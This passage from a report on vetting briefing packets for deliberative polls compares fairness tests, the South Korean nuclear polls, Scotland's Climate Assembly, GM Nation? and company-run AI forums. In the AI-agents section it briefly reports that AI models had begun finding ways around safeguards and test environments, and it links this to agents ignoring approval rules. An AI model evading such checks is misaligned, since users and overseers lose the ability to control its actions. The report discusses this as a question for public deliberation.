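People who already argue for a position are much better able to notice what a packet leaves out. An organiser can recruit, say, 30 committed supporters of each side who had no part in the drafting, and ask them how well the packet presents their case and what is missing. Advisory committee members aren't suitable because they are used to the text and may have dropped some of their objections in exchange for concessions.

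A fair packet can still get low fairness scores, because partisans tend to see even neutral coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If both sides give the packet three out of seven, it may still be quite fair. If one side gives it five and the other gives it two, the gap deserves attention, but the unhappy side may just be more suspicious. Partisans also have a reason to give a low score if they know it will lead to changes. The list of omissions is more useful than the score, because the organiser can check each item.

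A blind test is harder to manipulate. The organiser takes the packet's statement of an argument and asks an advocate to write another of the same length. Supporters of that side then read both, in random order, and guess which one an outsider wrote. If 100 people take the test and can't tell the difference, about 50 will guess correctly, and rarely more than 60. If 80 guess correctly, the drafters have probably missed something that supporters recognise, such as the reason they care about the issue. The two statements could also differ only in style, so the organiser should ask people how they could tell.

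### Auditing what each side considers essential

A more systematic method is to check the packet against lists that the two sides have drawn up before seeing it. Take the disputed waste incinerator from the previous section. The operator and the residents' group each submit ten claims that they regard as essential to their case. Two people with no stake in the dispute then read the packet separately. They record whether each claim appears in a form its supporters would recognise, and whether the packet gives the reason or evidence behind it. Suppose they find the following:

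| | Operator | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the packet | 900 | 900 |
| Essential claims submitted | 10 | 10 |
| Claims that appear | 9 (90%) | 6 (60%) |
| Claims that appear with a reason | 8 (80%) | 3 (30%) |

The packet gives the two sides about the same number of words, but the audit shows that it contains most of the operator's case and only part of the residents' case. This is perhaps because the drafters wrote several paragraphs about traffic and smells and left out health and falling house prices. The audit also shows that the packet usually gives the reasons for the operator's beliefs but often reports only that residents are worried, so participants could easily conclude that the residents have feelings rather than arguments.

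The percentages depend on which claims are listed. Each side has an incentive to list weak claims, because every listed claim that the packet omits makes the packet look biased towards the other side. Specialists should therefore check the lists first. If they find that two of the four claims missing from the residents' case and one of the nine included for the operator are unsupported, coverage of the remaining claims is 6 out of 8 (75%) for the residents and 8 out of 9 (89%) for the operator. The gap falls from 30 percentage points to 14. The organiser then has three omissions to correct, two in the residents' case and one in the operator's, and one unsupported claim to answer or remove.

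An audit can't find an argument that both sides would rather avoid, or one made by people the organiser has not recognised as a side. The organiser could reduce this problem by asking specialists who work for neither side for a third list. The audit also measures coverage but not tone, so it works best alongside the ratings from supporters.

A test of balance is harder to use when specialists disagree about which claims have support. On catastrophic AI risk, one camp might list first a claim that the other considers baseless. Removing the claim would settle the dispute before participants deliberate, while keeping it could give it more credibility than it deserves.

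### False balance and equal space

The audit considers a packet good if it covers each side's supported claims about equally well. This differs from making the two sides look equally well supported, which experiments suggest is easy to do by accident.

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether reading comments from opposing experts changes how much agreement people perceive among experts. One group of participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Another group saw the same numbers and also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Even with the counts in front of them, the second group distinguished less between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were divided. On the issues with strong agreement, they were also less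 likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

Briefing packets usually have a very similar format. A packet might report that 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is raising temperatures, then print one paragraph from a scientist who agrees and one from a scientist who doesn't. Koehler's results suggest that many readers will remember a dispute even when the packet states the percentage.

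Expert panels could strengthen the impression or correct it. A panel with one scientist from each camp repeats the same format in person, but participants can ask the panellists how many of their colleagues agree with them. Koehler's participants could not ask this, and he measured how much agreement they perceived among experts, not what policies they supported after a weekend of discussion. His experiments therefore suggest a risk with briefing packets but do not test it directly.

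Allotting space in proportion to expert opinion would not work either. In a 400-word passage, the 3% of climate scientists who disagree with the majority would get 12 words, too few to state a reason. A more practical approach is to state how expert opinion is divided next to the disputed claim, explain why most specialists hold the majority view, and then give the dissenters' best argument and the reply to it. This gives readers enough to understand the dissenters without suggesting that both views have equal support.

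Equal space is easier to defend for value judgements, such as whether to spend money on protecting jobs in a coal town or on something else, because scientific consensus can't settle them. So drafters have to separate value judgements from empirical claims before deciding how much space each side gets.

Organisers can test a briefing packet for false balance before printing it. After reading the draft, test readers could answer a question such as "Out of 100 climate scientists, how many do you think agree that human activity is raising temperatures?" If the packet reports 97 and the average answer is 65, the layout is misleading people even though each sentence is correct. The same test can show that a packet hides a real disagreement, for example if specialists are split 60 to 40 and readers guess 90.

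This test needs a reliable survey of the right experts. If the camps disagree about who counts as an expert, as they do over catastrophic AI risk, the organiser would have to report results for several groups of specialists and test whether readers remember that the groups differ.

### Testing the vetting itself

None of the trials described above varied how the briefing materials were vetted. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* refers readers to the New Haven and Tanzanian experiments for evidence on separate parts of the deliberative poll, but in both, everyone who received information received the same version. These experiments therefore don't show whether participants would have thought differently if no stakeholders, or a different committee, had reviewed the text.

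There are practical reasons for this. The Tanzanian team planned two versions of its information but combined them because each group would have had too few people to detect an effect. Farrar and colleagues list the balance of information among the possible causes that researchers still need to separate. They also point out that if participants in a real poll have substantially different experiences, only some get the best one, and the poll becomes a less reliable guide to public opinion.

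Researchers could avoid that cost by testing packets on separate readers who aren't taking part in a poll. Vetting may help in two ways, by improving the text and by giving people a reason to trust it. Three versions would be enough to tell these apart:

1. The first group reads the draft as it stood before the committee saw it.
2. The second group reads the revised text, with no mention of the committee.
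3. The third group reads the revised text with the names of the organisations that reviewed it.

Any difference between the first two groups would come from the revisions, and any difference between the second and third from knowing who had reviewed the text. The experiment has no group that is told stakeholders approved the first draft, because telling readers that would be dishonest.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group would need about 392 readers (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2²), or 1,176 across three groups. That is more than most deliberative polls recruit, but affordable for an online survey.

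A trial that included discussion would need more people, because members of the same small group influence each other and their answers become more alike. If differences between groups of 12 accounted for 5% of the variation in answers, each version would need 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55 times as many participants, or about 608. A funder could begin with the cheaper experiment on readers and pay for the larger trial only if committee review changed the text in ways that readers or committed supporters noticed.

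## Cases in which the danger itself was disputed: nuclear power, climate and GM crops

No experiment has compared briefing packets with and without committee review, so the best evidence on how well vetting works when a danger is disputed comes from public deliberations on such dangers. In the four cases below, people disagreed about how serious a danger was as well as about what to do. The best documented is a South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, because the organisers published their minutes and both sides published their complaints.

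### Shin-Kori 5 and 6: two sides, two chapters

Moon Jae-in won the presidency in 2017 after promising to abandon Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction on South Korea's south-east coast. His government suspended the work, which was 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion, according to Participedia. After protests, Moon asked for a deliberative poll on whether to finish the reactors.

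The two sides disagreed about accidents, radiation and waste as well as costs, jobs and electricity supply. The first survey, of 20,006 people, offered danger mainly as a reason to oppose construction. People who wanted to stop construction could choose the risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima as their main reason, or the threat from nuclear waste. People who wanted to resume it could choose electricity bills, security of supply, the cost of cancelling, or jobs and exports. Anyone who supported the reactors because they thought the reactors were safe had to answer "other". The survey appears in *신고리 5,6호기 건설 중단부터 건설 재개 결정까지* (2017), a chronology told from the point of view of those who wanted construction to resume.

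A committee of nine ran the poll. Its members came from fields such as statistics, social science and conflict management, and none had a stake in the reactors. Professional bodies nominated candidates, and organisations for and against construction could strike out names. The government then chose eight members from the 17 remaining candidates and appointed a chair. *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (주, 이 and 박, 2019), a Hanyang University evaluation that draws on the committee's white paper, reports complaints from both sides. Supporters of construction objected that the committee included no energy experts, and an environmental group objected that the nominating bodies were conservative and friendly to industry. A separate verification committee, which audited the whole exercise, found that letting organisations strike out names had reduced the organising committee's expertise, because having done research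 on the subject became a reason for exclusion. It also thought this power to exclude candidates was one reason both sides tolerated the process.

The nine members organised the process themselves, so they were not an advisory committee in the usual sense. The opponents were a coalition called Citizens' Action, and the Korea Atomic Industrial Forum and the Korean Nuclear Society led the supporters. The two sides reviewed each other's text.

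The packet had 70 pages and four chapters. The committee wrote the first two, one on the deliberation and one on nuclear power and its history in Korea. Each side wrote one of the other two. In a random half of the copies, the printers reversed the order of those two chapters so that neither side always came first. This was the "separate cases" rule described earlier.

The committee also wanted specialists to check what the two sides had written. The nuclear society (한국원자력학회) had asked for a fact-checking committee in August, in *공론화위원회 산하에 팩트체크위원회 구성해야* (2017). The opponents refused to let anyone check their arguments. According to 주 and colleagues, the committee then proposed checking only the data and sources, and both sides accepted. Ten specialists, from a pool nominated by three scientific and engineering bodies, covered safety, environment, economics, alternative energy and geology.

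The opponents may have feared that specialists in nuclear safety would share the industry's assumptions, a real difficulty when most of the people who understand a technology work on it. But the compromise meant that no independent reviewer checked whether the arguments followed from the figures.

### Threats to leave, on both sides

The two sides first disagreed over the packet's table of contents. In August, the supporters proposed organising it around questions such as whether nuclear power was economical and whether the two reactors were safe. The opponents wanted to start with energy policy in Korea and the world, then cover the reactors. The committee sent both sides its own list of topics.

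Each side handed in a draft on 30 August and then commented on the other's. According to the supporters' chronology, they agreed at a meeting on 8 September that the committee would settle the common headings and that nobody would rewrite a draft the other side had already seen. Two days later, the opponents submitted a version with more than 40% of the text changed, which the committee said it would not use. On 13 September, the opponents rejected the entire timetable, complaining that the headings followed the supporters' point of view and that the committee was preventing them from revising their own chapter.

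The next day, the committee gave way on most of this. It withdrew its demand for deletions and changes, agreed to revise passages in its own two chapters that the opponents considered biased, and offered new headings. The supporters rejected all three concessions.

The day before the participants' orientation was due on 16 September, the opponents told a press conference that they would leave the process if their demands were not met. This account comes from their adversaries, the supporters' delegation (신고리 5,6호기 공론화위원회 건설재개 측 대표단), in its statement *국민과 시민참여단의 알 권리를 보장하라* (2017). The delegation compared the rewritten chapter to retaking an exam after seeing the answers. The verification committee, which belonged to neither side, confirmed the main facts. It found that the opponents had missed the deadline and altered their text after reading the other side's, and that the organisers had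 no way to stop them.

On 19 September, the head of the committee's staff asked the supporters to accept the new chapter so that the deliberation could survive. They agreed two days later.

The supporters soon made a threat too, after the committee asked two ministries to stop the state nuclear company and government-funded research institutes from working for the supporters' side. On 24 September, they said that most of their experts came from such bodies, and that without these experts two regional debates, a television debate and a video recording would have to be cancelled or postponed. The regional debate in Gyeonggi province went ahead without them. On 2 October, the committee ruled that researchers from the institutes could take part after all.

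Both sides thus won a concession by threatening to withdraw, and the delay left participants about two weeks to read the packet instead of the usual four. They were supposed to receive it at the orientation, but it reached them on 28 September. The government had allowed only three months for the exercise. A longer timetable would have weakened each threat, because the committee could have waited for people to calm down or looked for another group to write the chapter.

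### What the nuclear society wanted removed

The Korean Nuclear Society (한국원자력학회) protested on the day the packet appeared, in *원칙과 공정성을 지키지 못한 시민참여단 숙의자료 유감* (2017). The two sides had agreed to footnote the objector's view whenever they could not settle an objection. By the society's count, supporters objected to 19 items in the opponents' chapter, and the opponents accepted two objections, allowed footnotes for five, and left the other 12 items unchanged with no footnote. The society says its own side accepted or footnoted every objection to its chapter.

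Several of the disputed passages were about danger:

| Statement in the opponents' chapter | The society's objection |
|---|---|
| Moving people out of a 20-kilometre zone around the Kori plants would take more than 22 hours | The simulation put 1.7 million people in private cars with no traffic control. An estimate using American guidelines, for 158,000 people, gives five and a half hours |
| Tests found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the urine of a five-year-old near the Wolsong plant | The highest yearly dose to residents was 0.0006 millisieverts, less than a thousandth of the limit |
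| A nine-year-old victim of Chernobyl begged to die, and a father said that the accident had killed his daughter | No scientific proof links these cases to the accident, and the passage spreads fear |
| Finland found the reactor's containment building and emergency cooling inadequate by its own standards | The export plan failed because the Finnish buyer had financial trouble, and national rules differ without one design being safer |

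The society wanted all four passages deleted, but deletion would have been a poor remedy for the first two. The two evacuation estimates cover populations that differ by a factor of more than ten. Seeing both, rather than only "22 hours", would let participants ask which was closer to what would happen after an accident. The tritium finding is true, but readers may assume harm if they aren't told the dose.

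The Chernobyl passage is harder to judge. The society called its source a novel, but the author, the Nobel laureate Svetlana Alexievich, built the book from interviews. Such testimony shows what a disaster is like for the people in it, though it doesn't help readers judge how likely one is. A packet on nuclear power with no testimony would leave out something that matters to many opponents. A drafter could reasonably keep the passage and put an estimate of the probability next to it.

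Even the figures that specialists could check stayed in dispute. The opponents wrote that the world had built 27 gigawatts of nuclear capacity between 2000 and 2015. The society said the true figure was 54, and explained that the lower number left out reactors waiting for maintenance or licensing reviews. One extra clause explaining this difference would have settled the matter.

### From the packet to the weekend

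The disputes that the packet had left unresolved resurfaced when 471 participants met from 13 to 15 October. On the second day, experts contradicted each other about radiation releases and cancer rates near the plants. On the third day, they disagreed about whether the country would have enough electricity without new reactors. According to Citizens' Action, participants demanded during the third session that someone establish who was right before the discussion continued.

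The video lectures had already caused similar trouble. In their last lecture, the opponents told participants that 1,368 people had died because of the Fukushima accident and that thyroid cancer was two and a half times as common within five kilometres of a plant. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) listed both claims as errors and said that Japan's government had denied the first.

The verification committee strongly criticised the organisers for going ahead without getting the two sides to agree on basic facts. It concluded that this had exposed participants to the communication strategies of rival experts. It also called the imbalance between the panels a serious error. Seven of the supporters' ten experts worked in universities or research institutes and the other three worked for the nuclear company, while only six of the opponents' twelve were academics.

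It is less clear what the organisers could have done. A facilitator whom 주 and colleagues interviewed in 2019 recalled that each side held back information the other might use to attack it. The facilitator also doubted that both sides would have trusted a neutral text, and pointed out that some claims about nuclear power are impossible to verify or concern things that are hard to predict. An agreed list of facts would probably have been short, but it could still have shown participants which disagreements came from different assumptions, as with the evacuation estimates.

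### The result, and who accepted it

The committee published the results in its official report, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화 「시민참여형조사」 보고서* (신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회, 2017). Participants answered the main question three times.

| View of the two reactors | Before the event began | After reading and videos | After the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| Stop construction | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
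| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | 3.3% |

When participants had to choose, 59.5% were for resuming and 40.5% for stopping. Both sides gained from the undecided, and only 7.5% of participants switched sides. The middle column does not isolate the packet's effect, because regional and television debates took place in the same weeks. Still, the contested chapter clearly did not frighten participants into rejecting the reactors.

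Participants also learned undisputed facts about nuclear power. Out of eight knowledge questions, they answered an average of 2.8 correctly at the orientation, 4.8 after studying the materials and 6.0 at the end. The questions covered facts such as the number of reactors in Korea, the fuel they use and the country with the most plants. None was about the probability of an accident or its effects.

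Their safety ratings are also hard to interpret, because they measure how much safety mattered to people's decisions and give little indication of how dangerous people thought the reactors were. Both sides rated safety as extremely important, at 6.6 out of 7 among those who wanted to resume and 6.8 among those who wanted to stop. They differed more on the economics of power supply, which they rated 6.4 and 5.4 respectively.

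At the same time, 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. The Dissolve's *nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, an essay by a journalist who supported the phase-out, calls this combination contradictory and blames it partly on a tendency to avoid extreme options and partly on the money already spent. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, thinks participants put safety first but judged that the country could not switch to other energy sources at once. Isozaki's reading seems fairer to the participants, since a person can consistently want to finish two reactors and build no more. The method itself doesn't seem to favour nuclear power, because support for abolishing it rose significantly after a Japanese deliberative poll in 2012 (Matsui 2020).

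Before they knew the outcome, 93.2% of participants said they would respect a result they disagreed with. On the losing side, which wanted to stop construction, 90.4% were satisfied with the process, compared with 87.7% on the winning side. The government resumed construction and promised no new reactors.

The organisations were less content. The supporters' delegation welcomed the decision but regretted what it called unverified data, restrictions on its experts and wavering principles (신고리 5,6호기 건설재개 측 대표단, 2017). Citizens' Action complained that participants had too little time and objective information. The government still acted on the result, but the complaints suggest that the people who had written half of the packet gave it little credit for fairness.

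### The 2020 review: neutral experts and an empty chair

Two years later, South Korea's industry ministry began a review of what to do with spent nuclear fuel, which stays dangerously radioactive for a very long time. One urgent question was whether to enlarge the temporary store at the Wolsong plant. Moon Chaeseok reports in *Increased Possibility of Delay in Wolsong MACSTOR Expansion Discussions* that the store was 95.4% full by mid-2020 and that the work would take 19 months. Without more space, three reactors might have to shut down. Anti-nuclear groups saw the waste as a reason to stop producing more of it, and argued that nobody could sensibly discuss storage without also discussing an end to nuclear power.

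The review committee started in May 2019 with 15 members, whom the ministry described as neutral experts. According to Kim, in *Ministry of Industry*, the ministry said it had followed the example of Shin-Kori. That was true of the committee, but in the Shin-Kori process in 2017 the two sides had also written half of the packet and met the organisers regularly.

Anti-nuclear groups refused to take part, although Lee Sang-hong, an environmental campaigner, had earlier belonged to the group that prepared the review. By July 2019, Lee was speaking at a forum on what was wrong with the coming deliberation and how to fix it (programme in 고준위 핵폐기물 전국회의, *당면한 ‘고준위 핵폐기물 공론화’ 무엇이 문제이고, 어떻게 풀어가야 하나?*, 2019).

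Two members of the committee also resigned, and two more stopped attending. On 24 June 2020, six of the nine members present wanted to carry on as planned and three did not. The chair, Jeong Jeong-hwa, was among the three and resigned two days later. Jeong said that a deliberation without the anti-nuclear camp was a "tilted playing field", and called for a new committee under the president or the prime minister instead of the ministry responsible for nuclear policy. The ministry answered that the law gave it the task. It also accused the groups of contradicting themselves by praising public deliberation and then calling it unfair from outside.

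Both arguments have some merit. A group that stays away cannot fairly complain that organisers ignored its corrections, but the ministry was asking its critics to lend their names to a process whose committee and scope it had already decided. Anti-nuclear groups also had less to lose by staying out than they would have had in 2017. If the review dragged on long enough, the store would fill up and reactors would close, which these groups wanted anyway.

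The committee chose another chair and finished the work. Moon's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* reports that 81.4% supported enlarging the store. Anti-nuclear groups called the process hasty and invalid, partly because it left out residents of the nearby city of Ulsan. Asia Economy's *Review Committee* reports the committee's reply that it had written to civic groups in Ulsan and that they had boycotted everything.

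In the national part of the review, 96.1% of participants found the materials helpful and 92.6% found the expert presentations helpful, according to Asia Economy's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*. One of the main camps was missing, which these figures do not reveal.

### Scotland's Climate Assembly

The organisers of Scotland's citizens' assembly on climate change treated the danger as established. The Scottish Parliament had provided for the assembly in a 2019 act, and about 100 members met online over seven weekends from November 2020. Their question was how the country should change to tackle the climate emergency effectively and fairly, and the word "emergency" presupposed that the danger was serious.

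A stewarding group drawn from different interests oversaw the assembly, and a separate group of specialists advised on the evidence. Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that has made citizens' assemblies one of its main demands, had a seat on the stewarding group but resigned in 2020. It complained, broadly, that the assembly was too cautious for an emergency. One assembly member, by contrast, complained that the assembly had heard no climate sceptics.

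The two critics objected to different things. Extinction Rebellion accepted the danger and wanted the evidence and the options to match it, while the member wanted to hear from people who doubted the danger. An organiser could have satisfied either of them, both or neither, and the merit of one complaint can't be judged from the existence of the other. The two complaints therefore don't show that the organisers found the right balance, though organisers sometimes interpret criticism from both sides that way.

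The organisers had good reason not to give a sceptic equal time on whether human activity is warming the planet, because that would have been false balance. But leaving the subject out altogether may lead a member who arrives with doubts to conclude that the organisers are afraid of the argument. A page on the main sceptical claims and the replies to them might have prevented this.

The assembly went on without Extinction Rebellion and produced 81 recommendations. It could no longer say that the best-known campaigners for urgent action had checked its evidence, and it had lost the stewards most likely to notice if a speaker understated the risks.

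### GM Nation?

Britain held an official debate about genetically modified crops, called *GM Nation?*, in the summer of 2003, when the government was deciding whether to let farmers grow them commercially. People disagreed about the danger to wildlife and health, as well as about corporate control of food. Anyone could attend the several hundred public meetings or fill in the questionnaire, so the debate was not a mini-public, although ten small groups of invited people also met.

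An independent steering board ran the debate with government money. Its members included people from the biotechnology industry and from the campaign against GM crops. Before anyone wrote the materials, researchers held workshops to ask members of the public what they wanted to know. Contractors then produced a booklet, a video and a CD-ROM. The booklet set out opposing views on the questions from the workshops, mostly without naming the people who held them.

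Critics complained that readers could not tell whether a reassuring sentence came from a seed company or an ecologist, or whether a worrying one rested on a field trial or a guess. Leaving out names may make a text easier for a divided board to accept, since nobody's opponents get a platform. But it also removes one of the few ways lay readers can judge a claim they cannot check.

The government had also commissioned a scientific review and an economic one. Both came out in July, after most of the meetings, so participants argued about the danger without the most thorough summary of the evidence. As in Korea, the timetable did as much damage as any of the disputes over wording.

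About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and more than half of them never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. The sociologist Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues, who evaluated the debate independently, found that the wider public was less hostile and more undecided than the respondents. This difference, which no improvement to the booklet could have removed, gave supporters of the technology a reason to dismiss the result. In 2004, the government approved one type of GM maize in principle, but the company that owned it soon dropped its plans to sell it.

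### What the cases share and where they differ

In three of the four cases, the most damaging dispute was over how the issue was framed. Citizens' Action disputed the headings before the sentences, anti-nuclear groups refused to discuss storage apart from nuclear power itself, and Extinction Rebellion thought the Scottish assembly as a whole was too timid. Line-by-line review does little to resolve such objections, because by the time a committee has a draft to correct, somebody has already decided whether participants will debate the danger or take it as given.

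In the same three cases, the group most alarmed about the danger left, stayed away or was the first to threaten to leave. To a group that believes a threat is grave, a text that calls it debatable may seem worse than no text, and the group's name on it makes it more persuasive. But three contentious cases cannot show how common this is, and the supporters of Shin-Kori 5 and 6 used the same tactic once they had something to lose.

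The groups in the 2017 deliberation also had more reason to stay. An environmental activist told The Dissolve that campaigners had thought the government wanted the deliberation to justify stopping construction. They expected to win, and they had their own chapter to make their case. The groups that refused to join the 2020 review had neither advantage. Organisers can offer groups guaranteed space in the packet, a say in the headings and enough time to use both, though they can't offer a likely victory.

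Keeping both camps involved also has a drawback. The Korean packet of 2017 gave participants a vivid and partly unreliable account of the danger, with objections attached to only some of it. The materials used in 2020 and in Scotland were finished without the most alarmed groups and lacked any warnings those groups would have added. The other side can at least see an exaggeration and correct it in a footnote or when speaking to participants. The footnotes that the Korean parties agreed on in 2017 would have dealt with most of the examples in the nuclear society's list if the committee had been able to insist on them.

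## How public deliberations on AI have vetted their materials

Organisers of public deliberations on AI have mostly avoided the kind of question that divided the two sides in South Korea. They have asked what a chatbot may remember about its user, when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) should ask for permission, or how the law should treat software used in hiring decisions. People can disagree strongly about such rules without disagreeing about whether AI could kill millions of people.

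The table compares three of these deliberations with a survey whose respondents read a reviewed briefing but did not discuss it.

| Exercise | Who paid | Organiser | Who reviewed the materials | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll on the Colorado AI law, October 2025 | No funder named in the announcement | Stanford | No reviewers named in the announcement | Outside the announced topics |
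| Meta's forum on chatbots, October 2023 | Meta commissioned it | Stanford, with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team | An advisory committee, which also supplied many of the experts | Not among the questions |
| Industry-wide forum on AI agents, November 2025 | Six companies took part, but the announcement does not say who paid | Stanford, with the companies | Academics and civil society groups, some of whom also sat on the panels | Not among the announced themes |
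| University of Maryland survey, July and August 2025 | No funder named | Program for Public Consultation | Experts "from each side of the debate" | Mentioned briefly, with no question about it |

### A state law on automated decisions

In October 2025, Stanford researchers held a deliberative poll on the proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, passed in 2024. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the law covers predictive systems that make decisions about people, not generative AI. The 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of the companies that build and use these systems.

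The researchers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. The Colorado groups are small, so if about half of each supported a proposal, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly 18 percentage points, compared with 9 for the national groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after the event is more precise, but 52 people still give only a rough estimate of what a whole state would think.

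The announcement names neither a funder nor any reviewers. Organisers could easily include this information, which a sceptical reader will want before deciding whether to open the packet.

The political dispute over the law suggests that a briefing packet on it should be fairly easy to vet. Consumer advocates and the technology industry disagreed for months over how to revise the law, but StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI policy framework* reports that a state working group then agreed unanimously on recommendations. These covered how companies should disclose their use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing and loans, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, was more cautious, telling Birkeland (2026), in *AI policy group makes recommendations*, that "the devil's in the details" and that his priority was for consumers to know about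 a decision and have a chance to correct it.

The working group negotiated a policy rather than a briefing text, and its members could trade concessions. But groups that can agree on what a law should require can probably agree on a fair description of the arguments about it. No member had to concede that a disaster was likely or that it was imaginary.

### Chatbots and the first Meta forums on AI

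Meta calls its deliberative polls Community Forums. Its October 2023 forum asked what principles should guide how AI chatbots deal with users. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and each country's group deliberated online separately, in its own language. There was also a control group of 1,108. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users. Stanford directed the method, working with Meta and a consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team.

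The participants considered 38 proposals under 12 questions. The questions included whether a chatbot should tell people it is a machine, which sources it should use, whether it should discuss subjects that offend some people, and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with it. Each proposal came with background and arguments for and against. None of the questions was about people losing control of AI or using it to cause mass deaths.

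After deliberation, more participants in all four countries thought that AI had a positive impact. The share rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, and by about four points in Brazil and Germany. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose in every country, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Participants evidently heard and accepted some criticism of the technology, which weakens any suspicion that Meta had paid for good publicity.

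Alice Siu, one of the Stanford organisers, said in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* that participants' more favourable views showed the value of informed discussion. That is reasonable if the result concerns chatbots, but much weaker as a judgement on AI in general, because participants became better informed about only part of the subject. The forum could not show whether people who had also spent an hour on the possibility of a catastrophe would have become less favourable or found the warnings unconvincing.

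The sample also has limits. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its panels, 9.4% of whom took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's population by age, sex and education, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually interested in them. About 60% had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool. Where users and non-users differed, non-users were generally more cautious about the proposals.

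Later forums kept to topics related to Meta's products. In October 2024, participants discussed how AI agents should personalise their help and interact with users, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes another pair of polls, which asked 300 Americans and 250 Indians about privacy and user controls on wearable devices.

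### Six companies and a forum on AI agents

In November 2025, Stanford held a deliberative poll of 503 people from the United States and India with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, names several of the reviewers who checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, including the Collective Intelligence Project (a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence AI), the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights group in Washington) and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of the reviewers also answered participants' questions as panellists.

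This group was more independent than the companies' own staff would have been, but the Collective Intelligence Project also had other roles. It advised the companies from the start, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, and its own *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes it as having convened the public with Stanford and the companies. A group that helped launch an event can still correct its facts, and may be particularly good at spotting whose views are missing, but it is less likely to object that participants are being asked the wrong question.

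Participants favoured using agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more willing to accept the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing from location or language.

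The approval rule works only if the agent actually waits for approval. By September 2026, AI models had begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). A packet on agents written today would therefore need to explain how reliably agents obey the limits that people set. That subject would take participants some way towards the question of losing control, even if nobody mentioned extinction. A reviewer worried about catastrophe would probably ask for it, while a company might reply that failures in tests are weak evidence of how an agent that books flights will behave.

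Siu said that more companies would join a second forum in 2026, with a wider scope.

### What company sponsorship affects

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. An AI company has some advantages as a sponsor, because it can explain how its product works, pay for a large sample, and put the recommendations into practice without waiting for a new law. Its main influence is over the question, which it usually settles before any committee sees a draft.

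Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, provide a useful scale for this. They distinguish six levels according to how much power a company or other authority has given up:

- **Level 0:** The company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** A public process advises the company, which picks the question and decides when to ask it.
- **Level 2:** The public's decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance.
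- **Level 3:** The decision is binding, as long as it is feasible and stays within the question asked.
- **Level 4:** The company commits itself in advance to start a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, such as the planned release of a new model.
- **Level 5:** The public processes also determine when and how the company must use them.

Two Meta employees co-wrote the paper, which treats Meta's forums as a promising first step. The forums seem to be at level 1 by the paper's definitions. The advisory committee could improve the arguments about whether a chatbot should flirt, but Meta had decided to put that question on the agenda and leave out the speed of AI development.

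That choice could have an innocent explanation. Meta can change how its chatbot behaves next month, but no single company can decide how fast the whole industry moves. Participants also have some experience of chatbots, so they can judge many of the arguments for themselves. Still, companies have asked the public about the decisions that require them to give up the least. For example, the announced themes of the industry-wide forum did not include whether companies should build more capable agents at all.

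Executives can also easily welcome results that support what their companies already do. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, said the industry-wide forum's findings underscored the importance of "our key focus areas", which she listed as security, privacy and safeguards. A finding that required a company to delay or abandon something profitable would be a better test of its commitment.

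Fishkin said of the same forum that "we're building trust" as well as better technology. Trust is good if the technology deserves it. But organisers who hope an event will increase trust in AI agents have a reason to leave out alarming material, and reviewers should check specifically for such omissions.

Some supporters of company forums have made similar criticisms. The Living Library reprints part of an article by an advocate of public deliberation who had watched one of Meta's earlier forums from the inside. The writer, who also disclosed advising on an OpenAI grant programme, thought the forum valuable as a trial but said that a truly democratic process would have to give participants more power and be more public and transparent.

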